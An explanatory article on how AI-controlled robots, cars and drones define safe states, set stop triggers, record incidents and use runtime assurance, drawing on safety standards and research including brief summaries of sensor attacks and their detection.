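# Safe states and incident records for AI systems in the physical world: when a machine should stop, and how to record why

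## What safe states, triggers and incident records are

A safe state is a defined condition of a machine in which the risk to people and property is acceptably low, given where the machine is and what it is doing. Driverless cars, drones, delivery robots and other machines that move under the control of AI need at least one safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong, and a trigger, which is the rule for when to enter it. Their operators also need an incident record, a structured account of an event that begins with the machine's log and may end as a report to a database or an authority. People who were not there can use the record to try to establish whether a part broke, the AI model faced a situation it could not handle, a person made a mistake or somebody attacked the machine.

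Suppose a delivery robot the size of a suitcase is carrying groceries along a pavement at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. It steers using a camera and a learned model, which is a neural network trained on example images rather than programmed with rules. The model labels the kerbs, bicycles and people in each picture. Late in the afternoon, the robot turns a corner into low sun. The glare washes out the picture, and the model stops labelling a man who is tying his shoelace a few metres ahead.

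### From anomaly to design change

The washed-out picture is the anomaly. Safety engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" to distinguish parts of what follows, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of how cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) go wrong, takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. Here the glare is treated as the fault, the error is an empty stretch of pavement in the model's output where the man should be, and the failure occurs when the robot no longer steers round him. Strictly, glare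 isn't a fault, because nothing in the robot has broken, but the paper uses the word more broadly to include it, as is common in work on machine perception.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether a running system is still working within its assumptions. The robot might have one monitor that measures the age of the latest picture, another that flags overexposure, and a third that compares the camera's estimate of free space with the echoes from a short-range ultrasonic sensor. Simple monitors detect only a narrow range of failures. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that run on learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may grasp the wrong cup without setting off any system-health alarm.

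The trigger turns a monitor's signal into a command to enter a safe state, such as braking if the camera and the ultrasonic sensor disagree in three successive readings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a safety framework for such robots, asks designers to write down, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline depends on how far the robot travels before it can stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, the brakes engage half a second after the first bad picture, and the robot then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.75 metres before braking and about 1.1 metres while braking, or about 1.9 metres in total. If the man is 1.5 metres away when the glare begins, the robot cannot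 stop in time even if the monitor works perfectly.

A trigger can fail in two ways. It can cause a false stop, where the machine enters a safe state when no hazard is present, or it can miss a stop, leaving the machine running when it should have entered a safe state because of a hazard. Lowering the threshold generally reduces missed stops but increases false ones. To reduce both, the designer needs a better monitor or more warning time.

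The fallback is the controller or manoeuvre that takes the machine from normal operation to the safe state. It cannot depend on whatever has gone wrong. A robot whose camera has failed cannot use it to find the edge of the pavement, so its fallback might be to brake in a straight line using only the wheel sensors. In automated driving, the fallback is called a minimal risk manoeuvre and the safe state is called a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

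The delivery robot can safely stand still on a wide pavement, but stopping halfway over a road crossing leaves it in front of the traffic. *Safe-ROS* (2025) tested an independent safety supervisor on a nuclear inspection robot. The supervisor enforced a single rule, to stop when the robot was too close to an obstacle, yet the paper acknowledges that a robot that stops in a hazardous place may not be safe. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may also fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a set of safe states (no falls, no forbidden collisions), a stopping pose inside that set, and a fallback policy meant to drive the robot there. It then examines from which states of ordinary operation the policy can do so safely. A stop command is therefore different from a safe state, and the motion between them can itself go wrong. Gao and colleagues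 also distinguish between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. Even after the delivery robot reaches a safe state, something or someone has to confirm that the camera works before the groceries move again.

As the robot brakes, its software writes to the machine log. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a useful entry gives the software and model versions, the hardware configuration, the task, the relevant observations, the actions proposed and executed, any interventions, the timing and the outcome. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence from AI systems by how fast it disappears. The model's internal state in the processor's memory ranks first, since the next computation may overwrite it. Investigators can usually obtain it only if someone arranged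 beforehand to capture it.

The kind of report depends on what happened to the man. If the robot hits him, the event is an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury or property damage. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Legal definitions of an incident vary between regimes. If the robot stops just short of him, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. NASA's equivalent term, "close call", also includes events that cause less than $20,000 in damage or injuries that need only first aid, provided they could have caused something worse. A bruised ankle would therefore be an incident under the OECD definition but a close call under NASA's.

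Analysis then looks for root causes and contributing factors. A root cause is one without which the event would not have happened and whose removal would prevent a repeat. An event may have several. A contributing factor made the event more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. Here, the lack of a glare monitor could be a root cause, and a smeared lens that spread the light could be a contributing factor. Practitioners do not all accept this division. NASA (2000) told investigators in its mishap procedures to look for "dominant and contributing root causes", which mixes the two. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, drawing on aviation, holds that systems without single points of failure never have a single root cause and that it is better to look for contributing factors. There is wider agreement that investigators tend to stop too early. *Learning From NASA Mishaps* describes how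 they identify the part or person that failed and the immediate cause, but not the underlying causes, which remain and produce similar mishaps. An investigation that stopped at "Glare blinded the camera" would not explain why a robot with one camera and no glare monitor had a westbound route at sunset.

The last step is to change the design and run new tests before the robot returns to the street. The right change depends on the cause, and Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot hand that closes on nothing to show how little the event alone reveals about it. A "missed grasp" could have been caused by a poor estimate of the object's position, a calibration mismatch, a gap in the training or a late command, and more training examples won't necessarily fix a delay. Similarly, a thousand extra sunset pictures would not help the delivery robot if its real problem was a picture that arrived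 late.

### Breakage, limits and interference

A camera view can become unreliable because of a fault in a component, such as dead pixels, a cracked lens or a firmware bug. It can also become unreliable when the robot works exactly as built but can't handle the conditions, such as glare from low sun or condensation on the glass. Somebody can also interfere with the view by using a laser pointer or sticking a printed pattern to a lamp post.

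Car safety standards already distinguish between a system that malfunctions and one that works as designed but is not good enough. ISO 26262 covers the first case, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the second. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental disturbances under ISO 21448. They add a fifth category for combinations and have no separate category for attacks.

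The operating domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) that a system is designed and approved to work in. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the model, so the model's output may be unreliable. A system can receive such an input even within its operating domain. For example, a sunny afternoon is surely inside a pavement robot's operating domain, but the glare on a particular afternoon may be unlike anything in its training pictures. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of an AI system's inputs, training data, model or surroundings to make it misbehave.

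With older machines, an investigator could often tell a limit from an attack by checking whether the engineer's written rules covered the situation. The boundary of what a learned model can handle is implicit in its numerical weights and isn't written down anywhere. An odd scene and a crafted pattern can both push an input across that boundary without breaking anything, and in either case the log shows healthy hardware, a plausible picture and a wrong output. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, names limits and attacks together as problems that classical robust control theory does not address.

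Strong light can be an environmental disturbance, an attack or the cause of a hardware fault. Possenti and colleagues list glare and low sun as environmental disturbances. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how strong light from an attacker distorts the image and makes the depth estimate wrong. The planner then acts on that estimate, and the vehicle brakes or drifts. An intense enough beam also permanently destroys pixels, which is a hardware fault. In an experiment for *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers aimed a wide-beam laser at the depth camera of a small test car to degrade its obstacle detection and braking. They could separate attacked data from normal data because the laser's controller logged every switch on and off, synchronized with the car's own recording, but a real attacker would not leave such a log.

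A model's explanation of its own actions is a weak guide to what went wrong. *Lost in Fog* (2026) degraded the sensor input of driving models that state reasons for their actions. In one case the output changed from keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead to simply keeping the lane, on the ground that nothing needed attention, and it was as fluent as the correct output. The study also found that when the lighting changed, the stated reasons became unstable before the driving visibly got worse, so they may have some use as a warning, though hardly as a diagnosis.

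An attack in unfamiliar surroundings can be harder to notice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested image models against adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead them, then repeated the test on street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset without tuning the patches for them. Against one model, InternVL3-2B, the patches succeeded 35.4% of the time on the new scenes, down from 57.7%. But in the original test almost every failure was an omission, an empty answer that other software can catch. On the Waymo scenes omissions fell to 4.6%, and in the remaining failures the model marked the wrong place or the wrong thing, which downstream software cannot detect. Results for conventional object detectors such as YOLO changed far less.

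Some laboratory results are more encouraging. The method in *USAD* (2026) compares batches of images statistically. Its two measures caught 99.57% and 99.93% of attacked batches, while wrongly flagging 1% of batches with a harmless shift. But the tests used small standard images and a mild harmless shift, and a robot has to brake on a few frames, with no time to collect a batch. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that an attack detector can flag too many unattacked inputs under severe but harmless shifts. Recalibrating on harmless samples from the new setting brought false alarms back to about 5%, but a robot facing a low sun for the first time has no such samples.

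A washed-out camera picture should trigger the robot to slow or stop, even if the cause is unknown. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against continuing a high-risk action unchanged merely because the cause is uncertain. The diagnosis matters afterwards, because a cracked lens needs replacing, a system limitation calls for retraining or a narrower operating domain, and a laser attack should be reported to the police. For that later stage, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend starting from the null hypothesis that no attack was involved. Their advice is for AI systems in general, and it fits a pavement robot well because low sun is much more common than lasers.

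Human error can cause any of these, such as when a technician skips the lens cleaning or a planner draws a bad route. Companies' public explanations may not reveal whether it did. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that the robot firm Coco blamed a "deployment error" for making several robots reroute at once as they left their station. That phrase could describe a faulty map, a software bug or a dispatcher's mistake.

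### How the trigger and the record depend on each other

When the trigger fires, the system records the time, the monitor's reading and the command to brake as the first entry in the incident record. Engineers can later learn from the record if they set the trigger badly. A threshold chosen before deployment is an estimate from test data, and engineers can correct it only by using the machine on real pavements.

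Correcting for false stops takes more than a count of stops. If the robot halts and nobody gets hurt, the halt may have been needless, or it may have prevented an injury. Gao and colleagues note more generally that an alarm is not false just because an intervention then prevented the failure. To work out the rate of false stops, an analyst therefore needs the pictures and sensor readings from just before each halt, and a judgement, independent of the monitor, of whether anyone was in the way.

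Missed stops are harder to find because a trigger that does not fire leaves no record. An operator who saves data only when a robot stops will have plenty of evidence of false stops and none of missed ones. Tuning the threshold on that evidence will make the robot less likely to stop when it should. Other events also need to trigger recording, such as a bump against the chassis or a correction by a remote operator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, abnormal contact, human corrections and unexpected stops as well as accidents.

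Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Standards show what engineers and regulators have agreed to require, but not whether those requirements work. Formal analysis can prove that a trigger fires in time if the real machine and its surroundings match the mathematical model. Experiments with injected faults or staged attacks can establish cause and effect, but only in the scenarios the experimenters thought of. Fleet observation covers real streets, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may come from limited exposure, cautious use or chance. Accident investigations reconstruct single events in depth but cannot show how often such events happen. Machine logs show the order and timing of the measurements and commands that someone chose to record. Report formats show which facts can reach an authority. Studies in which several people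 classify the same events measure how much the stated cause depends on who classifies them.

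## What safety standards count as a safe state

Safety standards define safe states for one kind of machine at a time, and the definitions differ on whether the power should be on or off. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is usually safe once it stands still without power. A driverless car needs power to steer out of traffic, and a walking robot needs it to stay upright. Most of the standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where committees of manufacturers, safety engineers and other experts negotiate the wording. Companies follow the standards voluntarily unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

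### Industrial robots

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's documentation, describes them:

- Category 0: the robot loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the controller brings the robot to an orderly stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2: the controller brings the robot to a stop and leaves the power on.

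An emergency stop may be category 0 or 1 but not category 2, according to *Stop categories*, guidance from the motor-drive maker Lenze. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a robot could move again if its controller malfunctioned.

Cutting the power at once, known as a category 0 stop, is not always the safest choice. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold-rolling mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. A category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, while a sudden loss of power leaves the sheet taut and liable to break. In a fire, however, the article recommends category 0. *Stop and emergency stop function*, by the drive maker Kollmorgen, bases the choice of category on a risk evaluation of the particular machine.

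ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, also separates stops by purpose. The 2025 edition of its first part has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops. A person starts an emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button. A safeguard starts a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects somebody entering the robot's area. A normal stop ends a shift or a job. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the robot must make a normal stop safely, such as without dropping its load. The normal stop function is also meant to discourage workers from misusing the emergency stop. That should help investigators too, because an emergency stop in the log is then more likely to mean there was an emergency.

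The new edition sets a higher default reliability for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. Umbreit gives the default performance levels in the second part of ISO 10218 as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. These levels come from ISO 13849-1, which rates safety functions from a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. Level c means between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d means less than one. The higher level for the protective stop makes sense because workers rely on it all day, whereas the emergency stop is a backup. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, from a manual for ABB robots, warns that an emergency stop must not replace other safeguards. Designers may depart from the default levels only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

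### Machines that need power to be safe

A loss of power can be a hazard. The US workplace safety agency OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot arm drop on a worker. A gripper that needs power to hold a heavy part may drop it when the power fails. A drone falls when its rotors stop, so its usual safe states (hovering, landing, flying back to its starting point) all depend on a working controller and motors.

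Walking robots have the same problem. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a supplier to the industry, notes that cutting the motors on a 150-pound humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, therefore uses a category 1 emergency stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

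That stop works only if the robot can still balance. A fixed arm can also stop by cutting power immediately (a category 0 stop), which would make a walking robot fall over. The safety manual for Techman Robot's arms specifies a category 1 stop when somebody presses the emergency button. If the arm detects a fault in the emergency-stop function itself, it makes a category 0 stop, unless the fault is a signal discrepancy.

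ISO has not yet published a standard for robots that have to balance. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of the 2025 proposal for one from the British trade association MTA, explains that existing standards were not enough because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in about mid-2028.

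The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, belongs to the same family of ISO's *Robotics* standards. It is a committee draft under consultation and still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes drones, as ISO 10218 does, and robots outside industrial workplaces, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home even after publication. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, so the finished standard may not prescribe one safe posture for every robot.

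*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua news report by 周 and 张 (2026), describes a consultation that China's industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026. The ministry is asking for comments on whether to draft compulsory national standards for humanoid robots, including standards for their electrical and mechanical safety. The proposed standards do not yet impose any requirements.

Meanwhile, manufacturers have had to work out their own rules. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the robotics executive Melonee Wise complained that humanoids lacked even a basic emergency-stop button. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* acknowledges that such a button did not make Digit safe enough to work among people, and that the company kept its deployed humanoids behind physical barriers. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility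 Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot can stop or sit down when people are near. A robot that stops on its feet has to keep balancing, and it would fall farther than a seated one if the power then failed. These claims about Digit 5 are the company's own, and the article notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable around people than wheeled robots.

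### Road vehicles

The usual reference for automated driving is SAE J3016, a set of definitions from the engineering association SAE that divides driving automation into levels. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system can reach a minimal risk condition by itself within its operating domain, and at Level 5 it can do so without a limit on where it drives. The minimal risk condition may vary with the failure, the operating domain and the conditions at the time, and J3016 does not tie it to a particular stopping place.

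ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) covers the minimal risk manoeuvre for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. The aim is to stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, even if that takes longer, rather than to brake suddenly and hard. The vehicle may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for example by stopping in a lane. A temporary stop inside the operating domain, such as a pause when conditions change, does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the system can still drive.

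The manoeuvres differ in where the vehicle ends up and in how much of it still has to work:

| Manoeuvre | Where the vehicle stops | What it needs, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | In traffic, straight ahead | Brakes and enough stability to hold its line |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | Within its own lane | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane |
| Road-shoulder stop (type 3) | On the shoulder, out of traffic | All of these, and a way to check that the path to the shoulder is clear |

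ISO 23793-1 sets requirements and test procedures for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. ISO 23793-2 covers the road-shoulder stop. ISO registered this second part as a project in August 2024 and has not yet published it.

J3016 is ambiguous about whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, proposes two terms to address this in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including the limits of its automated driving system. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any weakness in the automated system.

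Smith compares breaking a driveshaft with hitting a deer. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If the collision destroys critical sensors, the car can still move, but its automated system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best the system can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. By Smith's definition, the system has failed, although the failure may be forgivable.

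The distinction affects what a manufacturer promises when it calls a system Level 4. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can manage, any system that reliably stops the car will always reach one. Even a system that can only stop in its current lane would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer be a separate category. Smith would instead set a minimum standard that the car should stop outside an active lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

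He acknowledges that his proposal requires somebody to draw a difficult line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle. It is hard to say which side a brake actuator belongs on, and the line is harder still to draw in a vehicle designed from the start to be driverless. But the distinction would be valuable in an incident record. If an entry states only that a car "reached a minimal risk condition", a reader cannot tell whether it stopped in the lane because snow blocked the road or because its own sensors had failed. ISO 23793-1 does not resolve this, since its straight stop and in-lane stop both lead to a minimal risk condition, whatever kept the car from reaching the shoulder.

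### Choosing among safe states

A machine often has more than one safe state, and its designers can rank them. Smith suggests a hierarchy for cars, from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. The best choice depends on the problem. Driving to the hospital makes sense if a passenger is having a heart attack, but not if the brakes are failing. ISO 23793-1 allows for some changes to the type of manoeuvre while it is under way, which matters if a car loses a function on its way to a better stopping place.

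Slowing down can be an intermediate step. Umbreit lists reduced speed, capped at 250 millimetres per second, as a mandatory safety function in the second part of ISO 10218. The standard also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops according to how close people are. The grocery robot on the pavement could use a similar hierarchy of slowing to a crawl, pulling over, or stopping where it is. It could not simply adopt the factory rules, because ISO 10218 excludes service robots in places open to the public.

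What a machine can do after a fault depends on whether its design is fail-safe or fail-operational. A fail-safe design enters a safe state when it loses a function. For example, a robot arm might have a brake that a spring closes when the current stops. A fail-operational design keeps the necessary functions working after a fault, at least long enough to complete the fallback. It might use a second power supply, a second computer or extra sensors, which add cost and weight and can themselves break. Many fixed arms can rely on fail-safe brakes, but a car in fast traffic needs some fail-operational functions to reach the shoulder, and a drone needs them to land.

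Designers do not make a machine with inadequate backup safer by expecting less of it. Smith argues that when an automated car loses its main power supply and has no adequate backup, it should still stop in the same place, even though it may not be able to get there.

ISO 23793-1 also covers the case where the automated system cannot carry out any fallback. It distinguishes the minimal risk manoeuvre from a "failure mitigation strategy", which is performed by the vehicle rather than the automated driving system. Under this strategy, the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its path if a catastrophic failure has disabled the automated system, or if the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car has not responded for a prolonged period. The standard leaves requirements for robust design to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

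### The missing rule for when to stop

The biggest gap in ISO 23793-1 is how to decide when to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. The introduction gives examples of events that could start one: a component fails, the vehicle is about to leave its operating domain, or a Level 3 driver does not take over when asked. The standard also has a short clause on triggering conditions. But the scope of the published 2024 standard excludes both the methods for detecting failures and the process for deciding to begin the manoeuvre, on the grounds that there are numerous possible cases and "no general agreement on classification of those cases in the industry". The scope of the planned part on road-shoulder stops contains the same exclusion.

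Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the requirements for an in-lane stop while using very different triggers. One car might stop at the first sign of glare, while the other might drive on for several seconds with a nearly useless camera image. Passing a test of the manoeuvre shows that a car can stop properly once the stop is triggered, but not that the trigger will come in time. Records are also harder to compare without agreed categories for why a car stopped, since two companies may give different reasons for the same kind of stop.

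This is easier with conventional factory safeguards. The robot stops when a worker opens a gate or interrupts a light beam, so the engineer can write the condition down exactly and test the switch. When the trigger depends on a camera and a learned model, the engineer also has to know how often and in what circumstances the model will fail to recognise a person.

### What standards can show about learned components

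Standards record agreed practice, but they can also have legal force. Umbreit reports that the EU published the references of both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A robot built to these standards is now presumed to meet the requirements of the EU Machinery Directive that they cover. ISO 10218 also requires manufacturers to verify and validate their designs, and it includes a method for measuring stopping time and distance. Those checks can show that the brakes work, but a learned model may still trigger the brakes too late.

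A highly reliable stop circuit does not compensate for a model that sometimes fails to activate it. If a robot encounters ten people an hour and its model misses one person in 10,000, it will miss someone about once every 1,000 hours. A performance level d safety function should fail dangerously less than once every million hours, so the misses are at least a thousand times as frequent. Not every miss would injure someone, and other sensors may detect some of the people the model misses.

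ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can supplement them with other methods. No known set of methods is adequate for Class III. The report describes designs in which a detector switches control from the AI to a backup, or a supervisory function keeps the AI's behaviour within fixed limits. Both resemble the trigger and fallback of an ordinary safe-stop system.

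TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It treats inadequate model outputs as a safety problem even when nothing has broken, and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the tests and the system's behaviour in operation. Neither TR 5469 nor PAS 8800 gives a universal limit for how often a model may miss a hazard, so developers have to justify a figure for their own machine and show that it holds where the machine works.

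### Leaving the safe state

Standards are stricter about restarting than about what should trigger a stop. ISO 10218-1 refers to ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, which requires a person to reset the emergency stop by hand. The reset must not start the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Techman's manual requires the user to confirm that no hazardous conditions remain before releasing the button. Under ISO 23793-1, an automated driving system that has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal operation automatically, although a person can take over driving.

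In a factory, the person who resets the robot can usually look at it first. A driverless taxi may have nobody on board to inspect it, so its operator has to decide beforehand whether remote staff may clear it to drive or someone must inspect it on the spot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the Machinery Directive, requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, says the machine must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely, and describes the function as a way to stop such machines safely from a distance.

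A reset does not remove the cause of the stop. Failure First's *Technical gap analysis of ISO and IEC standards* describes a robot that has learned a dangerous policy, which may remain intact after the power is switched off and on. A careful look around the robot would not reveal the policy. Other robots using the same model may have the same problem, so the operator has to decide what to do with the whole fleet.

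That decision may have to come long before anyone knows the cause. Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from the US technology investor In-Q-Tel. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment for what to do with it during that time. For the delivery robots, the plan might keep the whole fleet in the depot at first, then allow trips at lower speed on shaded routes while engineers investigate the glare.

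Brennen also wants organisations to settle in advance who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response, and to write procedures for reproducing the failure and preserving the affected system and its data. A technician who resets the robot and installs new software that evening may get it back to work sooner, but may also erase the evidence of why it stopped.

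## How to set a trigger: formal analysis of when to stop

ISO 23793-1 leaves carmakers to decide when a minimal risk manoeuvre should begin, and designers of robots and drones face the same choice. Formal analysis can narrow that choice. The laws of motion determine the last moment at which a stop can still succeed, and decision theory gives the probability of danger above which stopping is better than continuing. Both calculations need measured or estimated inputs, such as braking strength or the harm a collision would do.

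### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a machine use a controller that nobody has proved safe. This unverified controller, often a learned model, runs the machine in normal operation, while a simpler, verified monitor checks the machine's state many times a second. If the machine is about to enter a state from which no safe outcome is possible, a switch hands control to a backup, which carries out the fallback. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and quotes Lui Sha's 2001 description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

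The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recount how a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain, without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

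Drone makers can follow a published standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. It divides the work into steps:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data for impossible values, late messages and readings that contradict one another.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or the output of the unverified controller, with a threshold.
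3. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a climb or a landing.
4. A switch passes on the commands of that function and no other.
5. The monitor may return control to the unverified controller once its behaviour is acceptable again.

All of these parts except the unverified controller need rigorous verification. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a safety-critical function would normally need the highest level of assurance, the parts that keep it within bounds need that level instead. A company can then retrain the model without repeating the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on what the model does. ASTM nevertheless tells designers not to use the architecture to make up for a poor controller.

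The protection extends only to conditions in which a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and requires the designer to compute them and keep the machine within them. If a drone's monitor works in fog but its landing routine needs a clear view of the ground, fog is outside the coverage. The designer must then either develop another way to land or exclude fog from the operating domain.

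### The recoverable set

A machine can be within its safety limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can still bring the machine to a safe state without breaking a limit. For a car that can only brake, a state is recoverable if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the obstacle. Ignoring delays, the condition is v²/(2a) ≤ d, where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to the obstacle.

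The set depends on the backup as well as on the machine. A car that can brake and swerve has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake, and worn brakes shrink it. Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance for simple machines. For more complicated ones, the onboard computer can test individual states by simulation, using a method that Hobbs and colleagues set out:

1. Take the command that the unverified controller wants to issue and predict the state one step later.
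2. Simulate the backup from that predicted state.
3. Pass the command on if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a known safe state.
4. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

The proof works one step at a time, starting from a recoverable state. Every command that passes the test leads to another recoverable state, and if a command fails, the backup takes over from a state in which it can still succeed. The machine therefore never leaves the set of recoverable states, however bad the learned controller is. This guarantee holds only if the simulation matches the real machine and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover a car on a road icier than the simulation assumes.

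*Certified Control* (2021), a proposed safety architecture for autonomous vehicles, describes the boundary of this set as the switching condition in the Simplex architecture. In practice the switch has to happen earlier, because sensors are imprecise, computers check the state at intervals, and brakes take time to engage. F3269 therefore uses two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the safety system has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside it, leaving room for recovery.

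A wider margin gives more protection but causes more interruptions. Auto GCAS engineers studied pilots to find a compromise. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached their comfort limit. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That figure applies to trained fighter pilots, and a pedestrian near a delivery robot might want it to brake much sooner.

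### The time budget

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. As an illustration, take a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that needs 0.3 seconds to detect a problem and apply the brakes, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second:

- Distance covered during the delay: 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres
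- Total: 23.25 metres, or about 23 metres

A trigger that fires when a person is 20 metres ahead is therefore too late. The margin must also allow for worse conditions. If a wet road halves the braking force, the total rises to 42 metres. If the monitor also waits for two more camera readings, a tenth of a second apart, to rule out a momentary glitch, the car travels another 3 metres.

The same equation can set a speed limit. Suppose glare reduces the distance at which the car can recognise a person to 15 metres. With the dry-road figures, the car can stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 11.7 metres per second (42 km/h). Slowing down as visibility falls keeps the car inside the recoverable set and may avoid the need for a full stop.

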